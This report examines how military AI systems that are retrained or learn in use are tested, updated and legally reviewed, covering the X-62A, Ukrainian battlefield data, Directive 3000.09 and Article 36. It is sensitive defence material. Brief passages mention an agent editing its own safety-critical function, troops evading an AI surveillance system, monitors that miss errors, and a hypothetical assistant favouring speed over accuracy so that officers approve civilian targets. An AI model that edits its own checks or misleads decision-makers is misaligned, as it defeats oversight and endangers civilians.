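Frequent changes also limit how much evidence the flights provide about any one agent. The Aviationist (2026) reports 12 flights in December 2022, which ACE shared with an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. With four developers and almost daily reprogramming, a particular version may have flown only once or twice. The 21 flights therefore show that the team could change an agent overnight and fly it safely under supervision, but they can't all be counted as evidence for the version that flew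 last.

Safety pilots supervised the agents, and software limits called "safety trips" were meant to prevent collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and improper use of weapons. The War Zone describes the trips as part of the agents. If so, engineers would need to check after each update that the limits still worked. The pilot's switch was independent of the AI, but a drone would not have one. The school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

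### From dogfights to live sensors

The Air Force was confident enough in the X-62A to put its civilian head, Frank Kendall, aboard in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

In a later project called Have Remy, students at the school helped Lockheed Martin develop an agent that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims that the agent flew more than 100 test points, which are planned measurements, not separate flights. The company says its engineers recreated the agent's real behaviour in simulation, then developed and tested updates within hours before sending them to the aircraft. It calls this "fly-fix-fly". The Aviationist found it unclear from the announcement whether flights and retraining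 alternated or the project ran only once from simulation to flight.

Engineers can recreate a flight in simulation to find out which part to fix. If the simulated aircraft behaves differently from the real one, they can correct the simulator and retrain the agent in the corrected version. If the two match and the agent still chose badly, the fault is probably in the agent or its training. But reproducing a past flight doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for a manoeuvre nobody has flown.

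In April 2026 the school ran two more programmes. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in HAVE HEAT an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Earlier agents had used simulated target data. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested an outside developer's agent and stricter software rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, but does not give the number of failed attempts.

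The Air Force and the company say that ground testing for the infrared work took three months or less. This is compatible with updates in hours, because retraining an installed agent can be quick even if connecting one to a new sensor is slow. The Air Force next plans to add a radar and more computing power. Each addition will need similar integration work, and agents trained on infrared data will have to learn to use the radar.

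### Ukraine's combat recordings

Ukraine has recordings of real combat, which exercises over California cannot provide. On 12 March 2026 it announced that allies could use its battlefield data to train AI software for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence controls access to its battlefield data. Its announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukrainian companies and foreign partners can train models on a platform at one of the ministry's centres, without direct access to sensitive databases. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, published by Euromaidan Press, describes the partners as eligible allies and says the models are for semi-autonomous weapons.

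Keeping the databases closed protects information that Russia could use, such as where Ukrainian drones fly, but it may also make faults harder to trace. If a partner's model keeps mistaking tractors for armoured vehicles, the cause could be a batch of wrongly labelled images, and the partner might need the ministry's help to find them.

Millions of frames also provide less evidence than the number suggests, because many are nearly identical. Three million frames from 30,000 flights, for example, would average 100 per flight, many of them showing the same vehicle from nearly the same angle. If developers split the frames at random between training and testing, the test set will contain near-copies of training images and the score will be too high. Developers can avoid this by reserving whole flights for testing. Reserving the most recent flights is better still, because the model will face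 disguises that the enemy adopts after the training data is collected.

Neural networks trained on this data already identify ground and air targets in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system. The ministry says the data is continuously updated, but gives no schedule for updating the models and no accuracy figures. Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that pilots still fly most Ukrainian drones. The head of the ministry's AI centre told Hunder that his goal for the coming years is a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command.

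The most detailed account of a combat update is second-hand. According to West and colleagues, Russian forces began using camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer programmers elsewhere, who retrained the model and within days issued a patch that let the drones find Russian positions again.

The story is plausible, and a few days is impressively fast for such a repair. But it includes no detection rates from before and after the patch, and no count of false alarms. A network that learns to treat netting as a sign of a hidden vehicle would find more Russian positions, but it may also start to mark netted greenhouses.

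West and colleagues also describe a US exercise in which Marines evaded a surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. They argue that retraining the system on recordings of them would have stopped these tricks from working the next day. The exercise staff could have labelled those recordings by asking the Marines where they had been, but they could not ask an enemy who hid successfully.

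### When a better model makes a worse team

An operator learns where a recognition model tends to fail and checks its answers more carefully in those cases. After an update, this experience may be out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with an online game.

Players had to decide whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or work out the correct answer themselves. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and doing the work themselves earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would make no money on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn anything, players had to learn the rule behind Marvin's mistakes, for example, that it failed on blue squares.

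After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update added no new kinds of error, and their teams improved. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. For other players, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly, and their teams did worse than they would have without the update. Their results settled again once they had learned the new pattern.

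The harm fell on players who had learned from experience. A player who always accepted Marvin's advice would have gone from breaking even to earning about a cent per object after either update (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1). A military equivalent would be an update that helps recruits but misleads the most skilled operators.

The same thing can happen with a drone operator who reviews 100 detections. The old model gets 90 right. The operator knows the 10 kinds of case on which it fails, checks those and gets 8 right, so the team scores 98. An update then fixes 7 of the 10 errors but introduces 4 new ones, which raises the model's own score to 93. The operator still checks the original 10 cases and gets 8 right, but accepts the other 90 without checking, and 4 of those are now wrong. The team's score falls from 98 to 94, although the model has improved.

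Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Here C is 86/90, or about 96%, so a team can get worse even when C is high. They also trained pairs of models for three real tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans). In all six pairs, the second model performed better overall, but C ranged from only 40% to 76%. The first models learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000, a much larger increase than most updates in the field would involve, so C would probably be higher for a typical update.

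Developers can reduce the problem during retraining by adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L + λD

L is the usual measure of error. D is the same measure, counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of D. With λ at 1, a mistake on such a case counts double. In the experiments, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably. An armed force might accept a model that scores 92 instead of 93 if its new errors fall where operators already check.

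The game had simple rules, and its players, who were hired online, learned the result of every decision immediately. Combat operators are better trained but may not learn for days, or ever, whether a detection was right, so they could take much longer to notice that an update had changed the model's weaknesses.

### What to tell a commander

The usual announcement, that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, could do harm on its own. The table continues the drone example with different kinds of notice, and assumes that the operator gets 80% of checked cases right:

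| What the operator does after the update | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps checking the old 10 cases | 94 |
| Hears only that accuracy has risen, and stops checking | 93 |
| Learns of the 4 new errors, and checks those as well as the old 10 | 97.2 |
| Also learns which 7 errors the update fixed, and stops checking those | 98.6 |

A commander therefore needs to know which kinds of case have got worse, in terms operators can recognise, such as "misses more vehicles under snow". The notice should also state what conditions the tests covered, so that a unit moving from open fields to a city knows it has no results for streets. The commander also needs to know how to restore the old version.

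Engineers can produce much of this by running both versions on the same recordings and listing the cases that only the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips and examines whether signals available while a language model is running can predict them. As its title states, no signal did so universally. Developers therefore have no general way to skip the comparison, which works only where somebody knows the right answers.

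Counting these flips also misses some changes that matter to operators. *MUSCLE* (2024) points out that both versions can be wrong in different ways. If the old model labelled an ambulance as a lorry and the new one labels it as a missile launcher, the change isn't a negative flip, because the old label was also wrong. But the update has turned a harmless mistake into one that could lead to an attack on the ambulance.

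Telling people about an update won't always change their habits. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which a simple notice of the update helped repair trust after failures. Restoring trust is useful only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Operators would probably learn more from an hour reviewing recordings that the new version gets wrong than from a notice.

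Commanders also need evidence from outside the system. *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University (Annett and Giordano, 2026), warns that without continuous checks, commanders may act on how effective an AI system appears to be. Suppose one model picks a target and then judges from drone video whether the strike destroyed it. If an update made the model mistake decoys for tanks, it would also report destroyed decoys as destroyed tanks, and the results would look excellent. Photographs from another source or a patrol to the site could reveal the error.

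### Several versions at once

Units at a front will rarely all update their systems on the same day, so their versions will often differ. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes changes in one system over time from differences between copies at separate sites. In his medical examples, a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update may get two different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily right. A doctor may also get different diagnoses when moving between hospitals that retrain the system on their own patients.

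If two brigades retrained their drones locally, an operator who transferred between them would face the second problem. The brigades' models could differ even if they were trained on the same recordings, because the order of training can change the result. West and colleagues see a similar risk in the Ukrainian camouflage repair, since units that make their own arrangements with programmers may end up with incompatible, unchecked systems. They propose a specialist support unit to manage such changes across the Australian force.

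Training one model centrally and sending everyone the same file avoids most of these differences, but it is slower and gives less weight to local conditions. It also spreads any fault to the whole force. Tseng promises "fleet learning", in which every aircraft always has the best available AI pilot. If that pilot had an undetected weakness against one manoeuvre, an enemy who found the weakness could exploit it against every aircraft.

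A force could instead send the update to one unit first and compare its results with those of units on the old version. Two versions would then be in use for a few days, so a system like DELTA should label each detection with the version that produced it. Otherwise a commander might treat two reports of a tank as independent confirmation, when both came from versions of the same model that are fooled by the same decoy.

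This is harder to manage when units lose contact. If a force updates weekly and jamming cuts off one unit for three weeks, that unit will go straight from version 5 to version 8. A notice that lists only the differences between versions 7 and 8 would leave out two earlier sets of changes. The unit needs a comparison of versions 5 and 8, and its operators need time to practise with version 8 before they rely on it.

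## US rules for testing a weapon that changes after approval

When an armed force updates a weapon's software between missions, someone must decide how much of the original testing to repeat. For US weapons, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further operator action once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a surveillance drone's classifier, even if commanders use the drone's reports to choose targets, and it probably does not cover Agent Network.

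### What the directive requires after a change

A new weapon first goes through developmental tests, which compare it with its specifications. It then goes through operational tests, in which ordinary service personnel use it under realistic conditions. If the weapon changes after its initial operational tests, the directive calls for further work:

1. **Check the safety features.** Testers confirm that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature, using automated tools where feasible.
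2. **Look for new operating states.** The same tests must identify any new states and "other relevant changes".
3. **Test each new or revised state.** Extra trials establish how the weapon behaves in it.
4. **Consider testing the whole weapon again.** This may be necessary if the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another.

The first step amounts to a regression test, although that term doesn't appear in the directive. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, directs the last two steps.

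The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A simple attack drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A table of which state can follow which would have 16 entries. If engineers add a fifth state for regaining a lost target, the table grows to 25 entries, so testers have nine more possible transitions to examine, as well as the new state itself.

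This procedure suits conventional software, in which engineers define the states. Retraining a drone's classifier can cause it to track ambulances without adding a state, because the drone still searches, tracks, attacks and returns. The definition also lets engineers count every weight as part of the state, but then all retraining would create a new state, and the rule would no longer separate minor changes from serious ones. The phrase "other relevant changes" covers the retrained classifier but gives testers little idea of what to look for.

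The directive doesn't use the term "machine learning" either. Its closest provision requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that "their autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before approving an autonomous weapon for use, senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each change needs testing, but the directive sets no limit on how long that testing may take.

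These provisions fit updates that people make, but it is less clear whether each adjustment a weapon makes to itself in use counts as a new "change". The tracked robot from Caltech and JPL revises its settings 72,000 times an hour, and nobody could test every revision. A sensible approach, which the directive neither requires nor rules out, would be to test the learning procedure across the range of settings it can produce.

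Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside what the officials approved. The directive gives no threshold for a substantial difference. If monthly retraining changed a classifier's answer in 2% of cases each time, up to 24% of its answers could differ from the approved version's after a year, although no single update looked substantial. Testers would miss this if they compared each update only with the previous one.

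Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment do not need senior approval. This exception would probably include a jammer that learns, but the jammer would still need testing after a change if it counts as a weapon system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior approval for urgent military need.

The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. The directive therefore covers cases where test results become outdated even though nobody has altered the weapon.

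More detailed documents followed. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets binding rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook offers advice on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems.

### A revision due in September

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive revised the original 2012 policy without radically changing it. A larger revision may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline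 was 3 September, but no new text seems to have appeared by early November, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, making them harder to change. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it.

NSPM-11 also requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system the security agencies rely on. If the department enforces this, a supplier could not quietly replace a model after the government tested it.

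### Why test results lapse

Suppose that a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n at 300, p is 0.99%, so testers who see no failures can claim a rate below about 1%.

The claim holds only for the version they tested. If 300 trials take ten weeks, testers complete 30 a week, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often the developer changes the weapon:

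| Time between updates | Trials per version | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 300 | 1.0% |
| Four weeks | 120 | 2.5% |
| One week | 30 | 9.5% |
| One day | About 4 | 53% |

With weekly updates, testers would finish the ten weeks with 300 successful trials spread over ten versions. None of the versions would have been shown to meet the 1% standard, and each would be out of date by the time its results were complete. Adding the results together would help only if all ten versions were equally reliable, which the tests were supposed to establish.

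AI agents cause a further problem because their stored memory can change them from one week to the next without an update, as Richard and colleagues point out. Under a rule based only on declared changes, the old test results would still count as current.

### How old results can carry over

Testers can keep using old results if the developer proves that a change affects only part of what the weapon does. If it can affect only a share q of missions, then

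new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q × failure rate in the affected missions

For example, suppose q is 2% and testers run 30 new trials, all on affected missions, without a failure. The upper bound for those missions is 9.5%, so the bound for the whole weapon is 1.0% + 0.02 × 9.5%, or about 1.2%. That is nearly as low as the bound that another 300 trials would give. The result is slightly less certain, because it combines two 95% bounds and its confidence level could be as low as 90%.

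An opponent can also change q. If it learned which missions the update affected and made them half of all engagements, the upper bound would rise to about 5.3%.

This kind of proof is easiest for conventional software with separate parts. If the computer that controls a weapon's fuse receives nothing from the map display, new display software cannot affect the fuse. The effects of retraining a neural network are much harder to confine, because one weight can contribute to many answers. Developers can design in some separation. For example, if a jammer adapts only to radars missing from its library, and the part that recognises known radars stays frozen, test results for the known radars still apply.

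Where there is no proof, testers can run both versions on the same recordings. If the versions give identical answers on 3,000 independent recordings, they probably differ in fewer than 0.1% of similar cases, so the bound rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. This works for a classifier but much less well for a flight controller, because a different steering command changes what the aircraft's sensors pick up next, and the recording soon stops matching the flight. Recordings also cover only conditions that have already occurred.

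Both methods depend on knowing exactly what changed. A software instruction in force since 8 September 2026 should help, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, so an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine could not keep its own edit to such a function without that approval.

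### Who would do the testing

In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee concluded that the US Air Force was not ready to keep up with AI development, in which systems are repeatedly used, retrained and tested. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and sustaining AI. Under its traditional process, a system goes through developmental tests, then operational tests, and then enters service, and testing ends once the system has shown that it can perform all its missions.

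Equipment is part of the difficulty, because aircraft have to record their sensor data in a form that developers can use for retraining, and then send it back. Commercial systems for doing this are often designed for a fast, constant connection, which a unit near the front may not have. The National Academies therefore expected trained personnel to do some of the retraining and testing in the field.

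The number of available test flights also limits testing. The committee reports that the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies more than 1,900 test missions a year for all its programmes. At the rate of the X-62A's infrared intercepts (27 in eight flights), the 300 trials needed for the 1% standard would take about 89 flights. Testing a new version every week would take about 4,600 flights a year, more than twice the wing's total. Simulation can replace many of these flights, but only where the simulator is accurate.

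DOT&E has also lost staff. The directive relies on the office to set standards for testing changed weapons and for collecting data after they enter service. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), about half the previous number. An office of that size can still write standards, but it will struggle to examine frequent updates from many programmes.

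Other organisations are taking on some of the testing. Project Agincourt, Hegseth's plan for a new autonomous warfare command, began in September 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. This could speed up testing, because the people running the trials would know what units need. But it would make one organisation responsible for both getting weapons into use and finding reasons to delay them.

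Monitoring after deployment also looks uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is only a rough guide to practice. The division that helps projects apply the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

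Programme offices also lack clear instructions on retraining. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They traced two hypothetical projects, one AI and one conventional software, through the planning phase and looked for guidance at each decision. They found good guidance on modular development and general cybersecurity, but weak or no guidance on what should trigger retraining, how to manage declining performance, or how to trace a model to its data.

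Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis list 20 that buyers may have to consult. They recommend creating a branch for AI within the pathway instead of a separate pathway. They studied the documents, not what programmes do, and an experienced office may handle retraining well without written instructions. However, two offices could reasonably choose different rules for the same kind of update.

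For agents in command and control, the problem goes beyond staff and guidance, because established test methods rely on assumptions that hold less well for agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the practices do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. They think testers could still support narrower claims if newer methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent uses only four named databases and cannot send an order, but "this system is safe for planning" would be too broad a claim.

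They also recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. An armed force might decide that test results expire after 60 days, or earlier if the agent gains a new tool. Choosing the period would be partly a judgement, since an agent can change a great deal in a week or very little in a year, but someone would then have to review the evidence even if nobody had declared a change.

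### The cost of waiting

Repeating every trial after every change could leave forces with outdated weapons, a harm that testers overlook if they consider only the risk of a faulty update. Suppose a base's defence system normally stops 85% of attacking drones, but a new tactic reduces this to 60%. A retrained version of the system would restore the old rate but needs ten weeks of trials. If 50 drones attack in that time, 12 or 13 more would get through than if the new version were already in use.

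Hegseth made a similar argument in a memorandum on counter-drone systems, signed on 28 September 2026. A spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum requires officials to weigh delay as a risk and reuse relevant test results from other parts of the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They must also issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

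The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to an announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This rule is sensible for an unchanged system, but testers may not know whether retraining has created a new risk until they test the system again. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, so some details may differ from the first announcement.

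The best answer to the problem of delay is to match the testing to the risk of the change. Directive 3000.09 already allows this, since it asks for "appropriate and tailored" tests of new states and reserves new senior approval for substantial differences. A test authority might apply it as follows:

| Change | Main concern | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's map | Operators may misread the display | Automated regression tests and a short trial with operators |
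| Classifier retrained on new images | Any answer may change | Comparison on recordings, then trials of the cases that changed and those where errors are most dangerous |
| New state for regaining a lost target | The weapon has a new route to an attack | Trials of the state and its transitions, and possibly of the whole weapon |
| New type of target | The weapon may be outside its approved scope | New senior approval and full trials |

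The weak point is deciding which row a change belongs in. A developer who is behind schedule has a reason to describe an update as minor, and may sincerely believe that it is. Test authorities could reduce this risk by running the comparison on recordings first and using the result, instead of the developer's description, to decide how much more testing is needed. They could then temporarily approve the retrained version of the counter-drone system at one base while the longer trials continued.

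The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, November 2024), covers AI across defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. A retrained classifier on an unarmed surveillance drone would therefore come under JSP 936 in Britain, while in the United States it would come under the defence department's more general rules for software and AI. JSP 936 also requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

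## Legal review of weapons that learn in use

A state's lawyers must decide whether its forces may lawfully use a weapon that has changed. They rely on evidence from testers, who find out whether the weapon still works safely. When the test results go out of date, the legal opinion based on them may also be out of date.

### Article 36

The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. The duty therefore applies before soldiers use the weapon. The treaty prescribes no procedure, so each state designs its own.

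Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the Protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not joined, although the United States was already reviewing its weapons before the Protocol existed. Some lawyers think customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, implies a duty to review weapons, but others find too little state practice to support this. Only a few states are known to carry out reviews, so many governments may have no working procedure for reviewing any weapon, including those that learn.

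Reviewers traditionally asked what a weapon does to whatever it hits and whether soldiers can aim it accurately enough. They did not assess the choice of target, which was left to the soldier. When a weapon selects its own targets, reviewers must also ask whether it can comply with the law on targeting, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

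The law sets no acceptable error rate. For decisions made by people, one international tribunal used the standard of "reasonable belief", and at least two states tell their forces to have "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers suggest that a machine should at least match a trained operator. A weapon that learns would have to keep meeting the chosen standard as it changes.

### When learning makes a weapon new

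The case for reviewing such a weapon again has four premises:

1. A review must cover the weapon's expected use. If soldiers will use it for a year, approving its behaviour on the first day isn't enough.
2. Nobody can fully test what it will learn. Reviewers would have to anticipate everything it might encounter, how each experience would change it, and whether the changed weapon would still comply with the law.
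3. A legally significant modification makes a weapon new. States known to carry out reviews generally take this view, and so does the Red Cross.
4. A modification counts even if the weapon makes it itself.

It follows that learned behaviour may need a fresh review.

The second premise is convincing for open-ended learning. If a weapon could adjust itself in one of three ways after each of ten engagements, it could follow 59,049 different paths. The premise is weaker when learning is tightly limited. The tracked robot from Caltech and JPL changes only four numbers and the gains that set how fast those numbers change, so reviewers could at least examine a good sample of the possible settings.

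Article 36 doesn't define "new", so the third premise rests mainly on the practice of a few states, and a government would have some room to dispute it. The fourth premise is harder to reject. If engineers retrained a drone's classifier overnight and changed how it recognised targets, reviewers would call that a modification. The effect on civilians is the same if the drone makes that change itself in flight.

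Under this argument, a state can't field the weapon first and review what it has learned later. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and by then the weapon may already have attacked someone in a way that nobody had examined. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The LINC boat software made a similar prediction when it calculated everywhere a boat could drift in the next few seconds.

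Suppose a weapon mistakes 0.4% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and reviewers would accept up to 1%. If learning can raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, the next review is due within six days. If the force has 200 of these weapons, each learning from its own experience, reviewers must examine about 33 a day. This schedule works only if the daily limit is correct. Engineers may be able to establish such a limit when learning changes only four numbers, but it is much harder for a network with millions of weights.

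### Aiming ahead and choosing a target

Reviewers would have less work if they could ignore harmless learning. One proposal is to distinguish optimisation, in which a weapon gets better at pursuing a fixed goal, from modification, which changes more than efficiency. The usual example of optimisation is a weapon that locates and shoots targets and learns to aim ahead of moving ones. It hits more often, but its goal stays the same.

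Even this change could affect bystanders. If the driver stops just as the weapon fires, the shot lands 15 metres further along the road, where people may be standing. Under the proposal, learning therefore counts as optimisation only if it doesn't increase the risk of unlawful harm. Learning to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed would not qualify, even if it helped the weapon destroy more targets. With that condition in place, reviewers mainly need to know how the risk changes, and knowing that the goal is fixed helps them little.

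A weapon that learns a new visual cue is a harder case. Take a weapon whose task is to attack military lorries, and which learns that they often have netting over the cargo. Its goal hasn't changed, and it may find more military lorries. But suppose 90% of military lorries and 5% of civilian ones carry netting. On a supply route where half the lorries are military, about 95% of the netted ones are military. On a road near a town, where 2% of lorries are military, only about 27% of the netted ones are.

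The weapon would use the same cue for the same goal on both roads, but most netted lorries on the second road would be civilian. A new cue for selecting targets should therefore count as a legally significant change, and reviewers should examine it before the weapon acts on it.

But they may not know that the cue exists. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which drones kill several civilians because of patterns in their traditional clothing. Testers had checked the drones against the region's usual dress, but the error occurred only when a drone saw the patterns from a particular angle. The drones could have had this flaw before they were deployed. A cue learned in use would be at least as hard to find, because it would not have existed during the original tests.

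The military lawyer William Boothby considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognise protected people more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen limits based on targeting law. One change could do both, so reviewers cannot simply allow learning that makes a weapon more careful. For example, a weapon might get better at recognising marked ambulances but start treating unmarked cars that carry wounded people as military vehicles.

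### Four ways to handle the problem

A state could review the learning algorithm and the limits on what it can change. This fits Article 36 best, because the review would be complete before anyone used the weapon. But limits tight enough to review may also prevent the learning that the armed forces wanted. The enemy would also influence what the weapon learned. For example, a radar crew might pretend that a jamming technique had failed.

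Periodic reviews in the field would let lawyers examine what weapons had learned instead of trying to predict it. But between reviews, a weapon could act on something it had learned that nobody had approved. Armed forces would also have to get lawyers and engineers to the weapons during combat. Reviewing only a sample of the weapons might miss one that had learned something dangerous.

The legal scholars Vestner and Rossi proposed continuous monitoring in 2021. Reviewers would first certify a weapon for a limited set of situations. Developers would then monitor its performance and report to regulators, who could reassess the weapon while it remained in service. This would reveal faults sooner, but only those the monitor could observe. It could detect that a drone had left its permitted area. If the drone mistook a civilian for a soldier, however, a monitor using the same camera might have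 no evidence of the error, and regulators might learn of it only after someone had died.

A state could instead prohibit learning in target selection and let people update the weapon between missions. Kwik mentions bans on learning after deployment among safeguards others have proposed. The main disadvantage is that the weapon would repeat its mistakes. The drones in Kwik's example would keep attacking people in the same clothing until someone connected the incidents and fixed the fault.

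Kwik's proposal would reduce this delay. Armed forces would report failures, analyse them and use the findings both in new legal reviews and in decisions about where to use the weapon. For example, commanders could ground the drones in one region while engineers prepared an update. Kwik presents the proposal as good practice because the law does not clearly require it. He acknowledges that some first accidents may be unavoidable.

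For target selection, a ban on learning in use, combined with quick, reviewed updates, seems the safest choice for now. None of the other approaches can reliably show, before an attack, that a newly learned cue is lawful. The case for a ban is weaker for steering, where engineers can set clearer limits, but the two functions are hard to separate completely. For example, a camera that adapts to dust on its lens changes the images that the target classifier receives.

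Software that only advises commanders may go unreviewed, because lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers use a chat assistant to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they write urgent questions, and the assistant responds by favouring speed over accuracy. The officers then approve targets that turn out to be civilian. Agent Network might go unreviewed for the same reason, although a state could choose to review such software anyway.

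### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also supports requirements that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

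This position does not rule out all learning. A weapon that adjusts its steering within narrow limits might be predictable enough. One that could learn to identify targets by any visual cue probably would not be, because its users could not anticipate whom it might attack.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The use of other objects can change before a strike, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use. Learning could increase the risk to civilians, because a weapon that learned to treat the bus as a target while it carried troops might still attack it once it was carrying civilians again.

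### What the UN talks agreed

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) prepared the text.

According to the 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. The draft also says that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its likely effects.

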